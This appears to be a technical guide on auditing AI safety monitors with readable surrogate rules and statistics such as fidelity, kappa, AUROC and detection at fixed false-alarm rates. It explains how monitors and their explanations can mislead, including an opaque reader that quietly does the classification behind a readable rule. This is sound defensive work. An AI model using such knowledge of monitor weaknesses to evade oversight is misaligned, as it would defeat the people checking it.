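J-Miner then drops variables found in fewer than 3% of messages, words from the instructions, and the names of the labels, such as "spam" and "toxic". It ranks the rest by Δ, the difference between how often a variable occurs in messages the classifier calls positive and in those it calls negative. If "cash" occurs in 70% of the messages the classifier calls spam and 10% of the others, Δ is 0.6. Gao and colleagues prove that, if both classes count equally, the best rule using a single variable has a fidelity of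 1/2 + Δ/2, or 80% in this example.

The program uses the top 16 variables to fit one of two rules to the classifier's labels. The first is a scoring rule with decimal weights, fitted by logistic regression. The second is a Boolean rule that joins at most five of the variables with "and", "or" and "not".

Ranking variables one at a time can select redundant ones, like overlapping items in a scorecard. This mattered little for two-variable rules, where the top-ranked pair matched 81.1% of decisions on average and the best pair from an exhaustive search matched 82.1%. Searching every set of 16 variables is infeasible, but variables taken in random order from the same pool did about 21 points worse than the ranked ones.

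With one variable, the scoring rule matched 76.7% of decisions on average over the six two-class tasks. With 16 it matched 88.8%, but the results varied a lot between tasks (all figures are percentages):

| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Scoring rule's accuracy | Scoring rule's fidelity | Boolean rule's fidelity | 16-word rule's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 98.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.0 | 92.3 |
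| Formality | 94.8 | 92.5 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 78.7 |
| Toxic comments | 85.5 | 84.3 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 61.0 |
| Film reviews | 94.5 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 83.3 | 69.8 |
| Sentiment | 90.5 | 80.8 | 84.3 | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 88.8 | 73.8 | 75.0 | 69.3 | 66.3 |

Toxicity detection is the task closest to a safety monitor's work. The rule disagreed with the classifier on 57 of the 600 test comments (90.5% fidelity), although its accuracy was only 1.2 percentage points lower. The accuracy figures imply that the rule was right on about 25 of those 57 comments and the classifier on about 32.

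Adding variables helped on only some tasks. Increasing the number from 16 to 64 raised fidelity from 75.0% to 82.8% for sarcasm but only from 90.5% to 90.8% for toxicity. I suspect that detecting sarcasm depends on many weak cues, while the part of the toxicity classifier that the approximation misses involves combinations that no weighted sum can express.

The rules did worse on HateXplain, a hate-speech task with more than two labels. Rules using 16 internal variables matched 66.0% of the classifier's decisions and rules using 16 literal words matched 65.3%, so access to the classifier's activations barely helped. The classifier was right only 62.2% of the time, and an erratic classifier is hard to imitate whatever inputs the rules use.

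Gao and colleagues trained all of these classifiers themselves from small open models. When they repeated four of the tasks with six models, fidelity for toxicity ranged from 85.0% to 92.0%. These percentages don't carry over to deployed monitors, because half of the test cases in each two-class task were positive. A deployed monitor may raise an alarm on one action in a hundred, and a surrogate that never raises an alarm would then agree with it on 99% of actions.

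### What the variable names mean

A rule that adds points for "hate" isn't a keyword rule, although it looks like one. On average, only 9.8% of the variables' activations occurred in texts that contained the word printed in the rule, and for toxicity the share was 1.5%.

Gao and colleagues refitted the weights using each kind of match alone. Mean fidelity hardly changed without the literal matches, at 88.6%. With only the literal matches, it fell to 63.3%, and fidelity for toxicity fell to 45.8%, which is worse than guessing. A reviewer who took the names literally and searched comments for "hate" would be applying a different, nearly useless rule.

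One example is a short complaint that a *Twilight* film is "soooo bad". J-Miner found the variable "amazing" active at the word "soooo", perhaps because the classifier associates drawn-out words with enthusiasm. A person can't confirm this by reading the text, because the text doesn't call anything amazing. The variables "bad" and "worse" are also active and outweigh "amazing", so the rule gives the right verdict, but partly for reasons that a person can't check.

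Absent variables are just as easy to misread. In a Boolean rule, "not bad" means that "bad" never reached the top three words for any token, not that the text is favorable. Some readings also come from tokens that aren't words, such as punctuation marks. When Gao and colleagues ignored readings at tokens without letters or digits, fidelity for toxicity dropped from 90.5% to 84.7%.

A deletion test gives some evidence that J-Miner's readings are related to the classifier's behavior. For each text, Gao and colleagues took the active variable that contributed most to the rule's total, deleted the words where J-Miner had read it, and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. For toxic comments it did so 59% of the time, against 38% when they deleted the same number of random words. The averages over the six tasks were about 61% and 48%. The readings are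 therefore informative, but in about four cases out of ten, deleting the words behind the rule's largest contribution moved the score the wrong way or had no effect. Only 219 of the 600 toxicity cases met the conditions for the test, and a deletion usually changes several variables at once.

Using variables with readable names also lowers fidelity slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into thousands of separate features. On four tasks, these features matched 91.7% of decisions, compared with 89.9% for J-Miner's usual variables. But they come without names, so someone would have to work out what each one means. Losing about two points of fidelity to avoid that work seems reasonable, as long as nobody treats the names as definitions.

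### Attributes judged by a language model

Most reviewers won't get the classifier's weights. They can still have a language model check whether each email asks for a password, put the answers in a table, and fit a card in the usual way.

Cao and colleagues did something similar with 21 black-box language-model judges, each of which gets a question and two answers and picks the better answer. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers, each with its question, and 87 attributes, including specificity, factual accuracy and harmfulness. For every pair and attribute, they asked each judge which answer had more of the attribute, then swapped the order of the answers and asked again. If the judge picked the same answer both times, they recorded +1 or −1, depending on the answer. Otherwise they recorded 0. This took 182.7 million calls, not counting the calls for choosing the better answer overall.

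They then fitted a logistic rule to each judge's overall choices, with one weight for each of the 87 readings. A positive weight means the judge tends to prefer the answer with more of that attribute.

The rules predicted an average of about 82% of the choices across 19 judges, with individual judges ranging from 71.8% to 87.0%. Cao and colleagues excluded the two smallest models, which chose the second answer about 80% of the time regardless of which answer came second. Their appendix describes the average as five-fold cross-validated in one place and as in-sample, meaning measured on the choices used for fitting, in another. With 87 weights and up to 50,013 choices, the two measures should be nearly equal, so the inconsistency probably doesn't matter here, but it would matter a great deal to a reviewer fitting 87 weights to 1,800 emails.

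A judge's 87 weights predicted 82% of its choices. Guessing would get about half, but a better baseline is agreement between judges, since pairs of the 19 judges picked the same answer about 77% of the time. The weights therefore predicted a judge's choices only about five points better than another judge's choices did. Some of the remaining 18% may be noise that no rule could predict. Each judge made its overall choice only once and in one order, so we don't know how often it would have repeated that choice.

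Eighty-seven weights are also far too many for a person to take in, but some evidence suggests that a shorter rule would work. In a separate experiment with four judges, Cao and colleagues fitted weights to reference labels, such as human preferences. Rules using only the six heaviest attributes came within 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points of those using all 87. However, the six were picked separately for each dataset, and the rules were fitted to correct the judges rather than describe them.

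### Who reads the attributes

In the main fit, each judge supplied the attribute readings for its own surrogate. An auditor usually can't get such readings from a commercial monitor that returns only a risk score, with no ratings of attributes such as specificity. Cao and colleagues also ran a second fit, closer to the auditor's situation, in which every judge's rule used the same readings, taken from the majority of the 19 judges. Average accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 82.2% with the judges' own readings.

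The choice of reader seems to matter little for prediction, but it changed the weights considerably. With each judge's weights scaled so that their average size is 1, the mean weight on harmfulness was −5.71 using the judges' own readings and −2.54 using the majority's. The mean weight on calibration, meaning how well an answer's confidence suits the evidence, rose from 1.92 to 3.26. The first rule describes judges that weigh harmfulness far more heavily than calibration, while the second describes judges that weigh calibration somewhat more heavily. An auditor can't use fidelity to decide which description to believe.

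The auditor also can't change the reader, the language model that answers the card's questions, after fitting the card. When Cao and colleagues kept a judge's weights but used another source's readings, average accuracy fell from 82.2% to 73.9%. Because the reader is part of the surrogate, whoever freezes a card should also freeze the language model's version and the exact wording of the questions, and refit the points if either changes.

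The 19 judges gave a usable reading, meaning the same reading in both orders, for only 27% to 64% of all pairs and attributes. Where two judges both had usable readings, they agreed 90.7% of the time. With single readings and no order check, they agreed 76.5% of the time, no more often than they agreed on the overall choice. A company that reports 90% agreement between its attribute readers should also report how many readings it discarded.

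The judges disagreed most about the attributes with the largest weights. When two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on which was longer 92.5% of the time, but on which had the more correct final answer only 66.0% of the time. Correctness had one of the largest weights, while verbosity had a fairly small one.

### When the reader supplies the answer

Suppose the reviewer puts "looks malicious" on her list, and the language model that applies it classifies emails much as the monitor does. A card with this single item might match nearly all of the monitor's alarms, but she would learn only that the monitor flags emails that look malicious, not which features of an email trigger an alarm.

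Milder versions of that case are harder to spot. J-Miner excludes the label names, yet its sentiment rule still relies on "happy" and "bad", which are close to synonyms for the labels. Gao and colleagues partly address this problem. On three tasks, they built rules from a single middle layer of the network, where reading the classifier's decision directly gave its final answer only 55% to 60% of the time. The rules matched 83% to 89% of the classifier's decisions, so the variables aren't simply copies of a finished decision, although the classifier may already have judged the individual words by that layer.

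A language model's overall opinion of an answer may affect how it rates the details, so a judge that prefers an answer may also be more likely to call it correct. The figures on correctness are consistent with this. Judges that preferred the same answer agreed about correctness 91.9% of the time, compared with 66.0% for judges that preferred different answers. For verbosity, the two figures were 93.5% and 92.5%. But the gap in correctness could equally arise the other way, with judges preferring different answers because they disagree about which one is correct.

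Gao and colleagues ran an experiment where the cause is clearer. They kept J-Miner's 16 variables and weights fixed and trained a small model to predict the variables from the text alone, so that the rule could run without the original classifier. They trained one version only to predict the variables and a second to predict the classifier's verdict as well, although in use the verdict still came from the fixed rule.

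| | True internal readings | Reader trained on the variables | Reader also trained on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fidelity | 88.8% | 91.1% | 93.3% |
| Mean F1 for the variables | – | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Fidelity, sarcasm | 75.0% | 84.8% | 89.3% |
| F1 for the variables, sarcasm | – | 0.466 | 0.363 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false readings. The second reader misread the variables more often, and its mistakes made the rule match the classifier better. When a mistake changed the rule's total, it moved the total towards the classifier's verdict 91% of the time. The first reader shows a weaker form of the same effect, perhaps because Gao and colleagues also chose its final version by how well the rule agreed with the classifier.

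For sarcasm, a company could therefore submit a genuine, readable 16-item rule with 89% fidelity, but a reader that nobody can inspect would do most of the classification. With correct readings, the same rule has 75% fidelity.

If people can judge the attributes, an auditor can test whether the automatic reader is passing on anything else. She has people fill in the card's items by hand for a few hundred texts, then runs the card on their answers. If the card matches the black box clearly better with the automatic readings than with the careful human ones, the reader is passing on something besides the attributes. She must keep the black box's scores from both the people and the reader.

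### Choosing attributes

The company's written policy is a sensible source of candidate attributes, but it describes what the monitor should respond to, which may differ from what it does respond to. Cao and colleagues gave four judges a written list of six criteria for their choices. The original 87 readings then predicted each judge's choices less well, by about three percentage points. The instructions changed how the judges chose, but did not reduce their choices to a simple weighted sum of attributes, so a monitor that works from a written policy may not follow it item by item either.

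The reviewer should therefore also read about a hundred emails that the monitor scored high and a hundred that it scored low, and write down whatever seems to separate them. The emails should come from the fitting set, since choosing attributes is part of the fit. She should also add attributes that ought not to matter, such as length, language, politeness and spelling mistakes. If the monitor penalizes poor English and the list has no item for it, the card will attribute that effect to whichever items correlate with poor English.

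Narrow attributes work better than broad ones. Two people can usually agree on whether an email asks for a password, but not on whether it is "manipulative", which also comes close to restating the verdict. In a small study by Cao and colleagues, seven people agreed on 92.3% of attribute comparisons but only 62.1% of overall choices. The researchers had picked the 23 pairs so that the differences would be easy to inspect, so people would probably agree less on ordinary emails. A card that is supposed to be checkable should leave out attributes on which people can't agree.

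### Checking the reader

The reader's overall accuracy is misleading when an attribute is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 emails ask for a password. The reader finds 18 of them and wrongly reports a password request in 3% of the other 980, or about 29. It is right on about 97% of emails, but only 18 of the 47 emails it marks as asking for a password actually do.

This distorts the card as well as the column. Suppose the monitor adds 3 points for a password request, and the emails don't differ in any other way. Only 18 of the 47 marked emails contain a request, so the average addition among them is 18/47 of 3 points, or a little over 1. The fitted card gives the item 1 point, and the reviewer concludes that the monitor gives password requests fairly little weight. The monitor actually gives them as much weight as she would want, and the error comes from the reader.

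To catch this, she should check each attribute on the card separately. Checking about fifty emails that the reader marked as having the attribute will show how many false readings there are. Missed cases are harder to find, because in this example fifty random unmarked emails would most likely contain none. She can find them more efficiently by looking through unmarked emails that contain a related word, such as "login", or that the monitor scored much higher than the card did. These emails are not a random sample, so they show what kind of request the reader misses but not how often it misses them.

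She should also ask the language model some of the questions again in different words. If its answers change on a tenth of the emails, the definition is probably too vague, and rewriting it will help more than refitting the card.

### Monitors built from readable rules

Gao et al. and Cao et al. approximate existing models. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al. (2026) build a new monitor whose rules are readable from the start. None of the three papers fits a short rule to a safety monitor that a company uses. The closest case is the toxicity classifier above, which is a research model.

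GAVEL monitors a language model's activations as it generates text. Its attributes, which Rozenfeld and colleagues call cognitive elements, are activities such as making a threat or directing someone to click a link. To train the detector for one element, they collect hundreds of short examples and instruct the language model to revise each one while thinking about that element. They record the resulting activations and train a classifier to recognise them token by token.

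Rules then combine the elements with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a rule against phishing stops the model if it is creating content and telling someone to click something, grant access or give personal information. The operator can edit this rule without retraining anything. Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that these combinations should reduce false alarms, since a detector trained on a broad hate-speech collection may also flag harmless discussion of ethnic cultures.

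The rule is itself the monitor, so there is no fidelity to measure. A reviewer can read the phishing rule and know exactly which combination of elements triggers it, but she can't read the classifier that decides whether an element is present. In one comparison, the average detection rate was 95.5% with the kind of activations that Rozenfeld and colleagues chose and 82.3% with another kind. If a rule needs two elements, and the classifier detects each independently 95.5% of the time, the rule catches about 91% of the cases it describes.

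False readings can build up over a long conversation. In most of the experiments, an element counts as present once the detector has found it at any token. Suppose the detector wrongly reports an element at one token in 1,000, independently each time. After 1,000 tokens, there is a 63% chance that it has wrongly reported that element at least once, and a 40% chance that it has wrongly reported both elements of a two-element rule. Real errors cluster, so the true figures would be lower, but a reviewer should still ask for false-alarm rates per conversation, not per token.

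The elements' names deserve the same suspicion as J-Miner's variables. The detector for "making a threat" was trained using a model that had been instructed to revise threats, so it might also respond when a model summarises a news story about blackmail or helps someone report a threat to the police. Running the detector on a few dozen harmless conversations of that kind would test the label better than rereading the rule.

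## Measuring how much discrimination is lost

Now that the reviewer has finalized her card, she can use the 600 test cases she kept out of the fitting to estimate roughly how often it agrees with the monitor. But if one message in a hundred is harmful, those cases contain only about six harmful messages, far too few to estimate a detection rate. So suppose she collects 10,000 new messages, and investigators find that 100 of them are harmful.

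| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 68 | 120 | 188 |
| Only the monitor flags | 22 | 78 | 100 |
| Only the rule flags | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Neither flags | 8 | 9,624 | 9,632 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The monitor flags 90 harmful and 198 harmless messages, and the rule flags 70 harmful and 198 harmless ones. We start with measures of fidelity because they need only the last column, which means a reviewer can compute them without knowing which messages are harmful. Measuring discrimination loss also requires the other two columns.

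### Agreement and kappa

*Agreement* is the share of messages that the monitor and the rule treat alike. If both flag a messages, only the rule flags b, only the monitor flags c, neither flags d, and there are n in total, then

agreement = (a + d) / n = (188 + 9,632) / 10,000 = 98.2%

A rule that never flags anything would agree with the monitor on 97.1% of messages, because the monitor leaves 9,712 messages unflagged. Agreement also depends on the share of messages the monitor flags. If the monitor flagged half of the sample, and the rule still agreed with it on flagged and unflagged messages at the same rates as here, overall agreement would be only 82%.

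Accuracy has the same weakness. *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output* (Biswas, 2016) gives the example of a population in which 20% of people have a condition. A test with a detection rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 25% is right 77% of the time. A test that flags 5% of the people with the condition and 5% of those without it is also right 77% of the time, although its results carry no information about who has the condition.

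The reviewer should therefore calculate agreement separately for the messages the monitor flags and those it doesn't:

agreement on flagged messages = a / (a + c) = 188 / 288 = 65%

agreement on unflagged messages = d / (b + d) = 9,632 / 9,712 = 99%

The rule repeats about 65% of the monitor's flags, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 71%. For most audits of a monitor, this is the more useful fidelity figure. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls the two rates positive and negative percent agreement. When a study compares a new medical test with another imperfect test, the guidance recommends reporting both rates, their confidence intervals and the full table of counts. It also notes that the result depends on the direction of the comparison. Here, the figure rises to 70% when we instead measure the share of the rule's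 flags that the monitor repeats.

The estimators printed in Biswas's paper don't match the definitions above them. For this table, they would give 70% and 1% instead of 65% and 99%.

*Cohen's kappa* adjusts agreement for chance. If the rule flagged 268 messages at random, it would agree with the monitor on an expected share of

(288 × 268 + 9,712 × 9,732) / 10,000² = 0.946

Kappa is the part of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the rule covers:

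κ = (0.982 − 0.946) / (1 − 0.946) = 0.67

A rule that never flags gets a kappa of 0, which describes its performance better than 97.1% agreement does. But kappa still depends on how often the monitor flags. If the monitor flagged one message in 1,000 and the two separate agreement rates stayed the same, kappa would fall to 0.13. Kappa also combines missed flags and extra flags into one number. In an example from Biswas, one test has a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 18%, another has 99% and 32%, and both have a kappa of 0.45. A reviewer can therefore report kappa alongside the two agreement rates, but not in place of them.

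Some submissions instead report McNemar's test, which compares b with c and so tests only whether the rule and the monitor flag different numbers of messages. On this table it gives a p-value of about 0.16, so a builder could write that the rule "does not differ significantly" from the monitor even though they disagree on 180 messages. The p-value would be even higher if b and c were both 1,000.

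With the true labels, the reviewer can also calculate agreement separately for harmful and harmless messages. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes this among its options for unbalanced data. The rule agrees with the monitor on 98% of harmless messages but only 76% of harmful ones, and that 76% includes eight messages that both missed. The rule repeats 128 of the monitor's 208 mistakes, or 62%. Overall accuracy would have been of little use here, since it is 97.9% for the monitor, 97.7% for the rule and 99% for a rule that never flags anything.

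### Error in scores

Two models can raise the same alarms with very different scores. If s is the monitor's score for a message and q is the rule's, the usual measures of the difference are

mean absolute error = average of |s − q|

RMSE = √(average of (s − q)²)

R² = 1 − sum of (s − q)² / sum of (s − s̄)²

where s̄ is the monitor's average score. Squaring makes the RMSE more sensitive to a few large errors. R² is the share of the variation in the monitor's scores that the rule reproduces. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) computes the RMSE, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) computes R², on artificial cases close to one decision. For a surrogate of the whole model, the reviewer should use real messages instead.

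A negative R² means that the rule predicts the monitor's scores worse than a constant would. Before concluding that the rule is bad, she should check for a reversed sign. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), reading the wrong entry from a software package's output reversed the sign of every local model and made a positive fidelity negative.

The average error over all messages mostly reflects the harmless ones. Suppose the rule's score is off by 0.01 on each of the 9,900 harmless messages and by 0.5 on each of the 100 harmful ones. The mean absolute error is only 0.015, and the RMSE is 0.05. The reviewer can avoid hiding the large errors by calculating the error separately for low, middle and high monitor scores, including a narrow band around the alarm threshold.

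She also has to choose a scale. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 differ by only 0.009, but their log-odds differ by 2.3, more than the log-odds of 0.5 and 0.9 do. Liu and Yang used log-odds in their audit of 32 stroke models. The language model's surrogates had a mean absolute error of 0.126 and the analyst's 0.186, so the predicted odds were typically off by factors of about 1.13 and 1.20. The language model's surrogates had their largest error, 0.269, on the neural networks, although Liu and Yang had expected tree models to be hardest. Log-odds suit medical risks, where the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 can matter. For a monitor with a threshold of 0.5, they probably give too much weight to errors on messages that would never cause an alarm.

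Large errors can also be harmless. A rule that returned half of the monitor's score would have a poor RMSE, but it would rank every message in the same order and raise the same alarms if the threshold were also halved. It would also score perfectly on correlation, another measure in DFKI's catalogue. The reviewer needs the labels to find out whether a rule has lost the ability to separate harmful from harmless messages.

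### The paired difference in AUROC

The discrimination loss in AUROC is the monitor's AUROC minus the rule's, both computed on the same messages. Some messages are difficult for both models, so the models' errors tend to be correlated, and a confidence interval for the difference should account for this. DeLong's method does so without resampling.

For each harmful message, the reviewer finds the share of harmless messages that the monitor scores lower, with ties counting half. She does the same for the rule and subtracts. The average of these differences over the harmful messages is the AUROC loss. She then goes through the harmless messages in the same way, using the share of harmful messages that score higher. If V₁ is the variance of the differences across the P harmful messages and V₀ is the variance across the N harmless ones, the standard error of the loss is

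SE = √(V₁ / P + V₀ / N)

and the 95% interval is the loss plus or minus 1.96 × SE.

In the example of six office-agent actions from the start, the tie with the test password affects only one harmful action, the deleted log, so the differences for the harmful actions are 0, 1/6 and 0. The differences for the harmless actions are 1/6, 0 and 0. The loss is 0.06, with a standard error of 0.08 and an interval from −0.10 to 0.21. Six actions are too few for the method to be reliable, but the width of the interval roughly reflects how uncertain the estimate is.

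Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, describe a free tool that calculates how many cases such a comparison needs. They criticize the common rule of thumb of 100 positive and 100 negative cases, which can be too few or more than needed. An AUROC of 0.90 on 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless messages has an interval of about ±0.03 by their formula for a single model. The number of positive cases usually matters most. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) calculates that about 500 AI interactions would be enough to compare two models against its chosen margin, but it assumes that about 30% of them are positive. If 1% were positive, 500 interactions would contain only about five positive cases.

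DeLong's test assumes that both models were final before testing and that the test cases are independent of the data used to fit them, as *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains. Cross-validation breaks these assumptions because each case helps to fit the models tested on the others. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models designed to be equally good. DeLong's test on cross-validated predictions found a significant difference in 21% of the pairs instead of the intended 5%. The share rose to 77% when they repeated the cross-validation 30 times. A reviewer should disregard a p-value from cross-validated scores and ask for a result on one untouched test set.

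The *bootstrap* is slower but works for almost any measure:

1. Draw messages at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. Calculate the loss between the monitor and the rule on that sample.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the losses.

Each round of a paired bootstrap must use the same sample for both models, as in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026). Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), who describe the *pROC* software package for these comparisons, say that 2,000 rounds are enough to estimate the first significant digit of an interval reliably, and 10,000 are enough for the second. *pROC* also keeps the numbers of positive and negative cases fixed in every round, which is sensible when positives are rare.

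If several messages come from one session, the reviewer should resample whole sessions instead of single messages. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC* addresses the same problem in pig blood tests, with several samples from each animal. An ordinary bootstrap treats those samples as unrelated, so its intervals miss the true AUROC more often than they should.

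A small p-value doesn't mean a large loss. When two models rank cases in nearly the same way, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. In two comparisons by Robin and colleagues, an AUROC difference of 1.5 points had a p-value below one in a million, while a difference of 5.1 points had a p-value of 0.0006. The reviewer needs the size of the loss and its interval, which she can compare with her margin.

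Robin and colleagues also point out that the usual calculation underestimates the AUROC of a clinical score with few possible values, and that smoothing the curve can correct this. Smoothing makes sense for estimating how informative the underlying measurement is, but when a scorecard gives different cases the same score, those ties are part of the discrimination lost.

### Partial AUROC

AUROC covers every threshold, including many that no company would use. In the example, the rule catches 70% of harmful messages at a false-alarm rate of 2%. If it caught all the rest as soon as the false-alarm rate went slightly above 2%, its AUROC could be as high as

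0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 1 = 0.994

Missing 30 of 100 harmful messages at the threshold in use can lower a rule's AUROC by as little as 0.006. A monitor with a 2% false-alarm limit uses only the small part of the ROC curve at or below that rate, so good ranking elsewhere doesn't help it.

*Partial AUROC* measures only the area in that corner, for example at false-alarm rates from 0 to 2%. The raw area is hard to interpret because its maximum depends on the width of the range. A standard correction is

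standardized partial AUROC = ½ × [1 + (area − min) / (max − min)]

where max is the area for a perfect model and min is the area for random guessing. The result is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for guessing.

Robin and colleagues used the partial area on 141 patients with bleeding around the brain, comparing a clinical scale with a protein in the blood as predictors of a poor outcome. Between false-alarm rates of 0 and 10%, the maximum area is 10% and guessing gives 0.5%. The clinical scale had an area of 3.1%, which standardizes to 0.64, and the protein had almost the same area, 3.0%. But in the region where the detection rate is at least 90%, the scale had 4.3% and the protein 1.4%. Because whether the two predictors seem equal depends on the region, the reviewer has to choose it before she sees the curves. DeLong's method doesn't work for partial areas, so she has to use the bootstrap.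 The interval will also be wide, since only a few harmless cases have scores high enough to affect the result. For the clinical scale, it was 1.6% to 5.0%.

Partial AUROC still averages over a range of thresholds. A company running its monitor at a 2% false positive rate may not care how well the rule does at 0.5%.

### Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate

For most monitors, this measure comes closest to what the reviewer wants to know. She should choose thresholds that give both models the same false-alarm rate on cases outside the test set, as she did for the card's alarm threshold.

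In the example, the monitor and the rule each flag 198 of the 9,900 harmless messages, a false-alarm rate of 2%. The monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful messages and the rule catches 70, so the rule's detection rate is 20 percentage points lower.

The interval depends on the harmful messages that only one of them caught, 22 for the monitor and 2 for the rule:

SE = √(22 + 2 − (22 − 2)² / 100) / 100 = √20 / 100 = 0.045

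The 95% interval is 20 ± 8.8 points, or about 11 to 29. Treating the two detection rates as if they came from unrelated samples would widen it unnecessarily, to about 9 to 31. With 20 harmful messages and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 0 to 40 points, so the reviewer could hardly rule out either no loss or a very large one.

McNemar's test is appropriate here because the question now is whether one model catches more of the same harmful messages than the other. *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves* uses it in this way to compare two methods of ranking candidate drugs. The test statistic for our two models is (90 − 70) / √(90 + 70 − 2 × 68) = 4.1, far more than chance would plausibly produce. With fewer harmful messages, the mid-p version of the test is a good choice. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen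 and Laake, 2013) shows how to calculate it in ordinary software, including Excel.

A scorecard might have a false-alarm rate of 3.1% at a threshold of 3 points and 0.8% at 4 points, with no rate available in between. Software often interpolates linearly between the two to estimate a detection rate at 2%, but an operator could only achieve that by randomly flagging some of the messages that score exactly 3 points. It is better to adjust the monitor's threshold to match the card's false-alarm rates and compare the two at 0.8% and 3.1%.

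Submissions also sometimes confuse a fixed threshold with a fixed false-alarm rate. In Robin and colleagues' data, the interval for the clinical scale's detection rate was 26% to 54% at one threshold, where the false-alarm rate was itself uncertain, between about 1% and 11%. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%, the interval was 33% to 69%. Reporting the first interval without its range of false-alarm rates would mislead readers.

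Detection loss describes one operating point and counts all harmful messages equally. The 22 messages that only the monitor caught could be a random mixture or all of one kind, and the total doesn't show which. The monitor and the rule also raise partly different false alarms, even though their false-alarm rates are equal. Each raises 198, but they share only 120.

### If labels are expensive

The reviewer can get much of the answer by labelling only the 368 messages that at least one model flagged, which is far less work than labelling all 10,000 to find 100 harmful ones. From these, the reviewer can tell that the monitor catches 90 harmful messages and the rule 70, or 78% as many, and that both raise the same number of false alarms. The only unknown is the total number of harmful messages, which also depends on the 9,632 messages that neither model flagged.

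She shouldn't calculate detection rates from the 368 alone. They contain 92 harmful messages, so the monitor would appear to catch 98% of harmful messages instead of 90%. The FDA warns about this bias in studies that establish the truth for only some cases, and recommends adjusting the estimates using a random sample of the rest. When harm is this rare, that sample has to be large, because a thousand unflagged messages would contain fewer than one harmful message on average.

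A shortcut is to label only the 180 disagreements and assume that the two models are right whenever they agree. This is a form of *discrepant resolution*, which the FDA guidance discusses specifically because of the problems it causes. Here it would count all 188 shared flags as harmful, including 120 that aren't. The rule would then seem to catch 190 of 212 harmful messages and the monitor 210, and the measured loss would shrink from 20 percentage points to 9.

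### Comparing three models

A loss of 20 points could mean that no rule this short can do the task, or that this rule isn't a good one. To find out, the reviewer needs a third model with the same form, the same candidate items and the same size limit, fitted directly to the true labels instead of the monitor's scores. She tests all three on the same messages at the same false-alarm rate. Two invented results show how to read the comparison:

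| Harmful messages caught, out of 100 | Monitor | Surrogate | Same form, fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 90 | 70 | 73 |
| Result B | 90 | 70 | 87 |

In result A, 17 of the 20 points lost seem to come from the rule's form and items, because a rule fitted directly to the true labels does little better. More items, or different ones, might help. In result B, the items are good enough to find most harmful messages, and 17 points of the loss come from imitating the monitor. The surrogate may have used its few points to match small differences among the harmless messages, which make up most of the data. Refitting it with more high-scoring messages could reduce the loss. Result B also suggests that the company could replace the monitor with a readable rule and lose little discrimination.

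*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* compares a black box, which reached an AUROC of 0.917, with an additive model with smooth curves, which was fitted to the labels and reached 0.900. The readable form therefore lost 0.017 before any attempt to imitate the black box. The paper also proposes measuring the loss from keeping a black box and explaining it as the gap between the black box and a predictor built from its explanations. That gap was small on the datasets studied.

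A surrogate with high fidelity can still predict poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Several surrogates matched their networks closely but predicted the real values worse than linear models trained directly on the data. The small part of a network's output that a surrogate misses may be what made the network better than a simple model. Eshbaugh's networks weren't classifiers, but the same explanation would apply to classifiers.

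The direct rule needs enough labels to be a fair comparison. With 1,800 fitting cases and one harmful message in a hundred, it learns from about 18 harmful examples, while the surrogate learns from a detailed score for every case. The surrogate may then catch more harmful messages than the direct rule. If it does, the reviewer can't conclude that the form has reached its limit, because a direct rule with more labels might do much better than both.

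### Good AUROC, poor alarms

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a separate study from J-Miner, examines how far AUROC and detection can diverge in real monitors. It tests monitors, not surrogates, so its figures don't estimate the loss from approximation. But it compares monitors by the same measures, and the problem it describes applies equally to a monitor and its surrogate.

Most of the monitors in the study are small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the visible text, or both. Gao set each threshold on separate negative cases so that, with 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate would be at most 5%, and kept it fixed for the test. One task was to recognize high-stakes messages, and another was to predict when the model would refuse a request.

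| Task | Monitor | AUROC | Detection at the 5% setting | False-alarm rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | Text only | 0.940 | 38% | 0.3% |
| High-stakes messages | Text and activations | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% |
| Refusals | Text only | 0.899 | 61% | 4.7% |
| Refusals | Text and activations | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% |

An AUROC of 0.957 came with a detection rate of only 64%, partly because the threshold was strict and produced far fewer false alarms than the 5% allowed. On high-stakes messages, removing the activations lowered AUROC by less than 0.02 but lowered detection by 26 points, with an interval of 15 to 43. On refusals, AUROC fell by twice as much, but detection fell by only 11 points. A reviewer therefore can't calculate the detection loss from the AUROC loss alone, or even tell which of two surrogates lost more detection.

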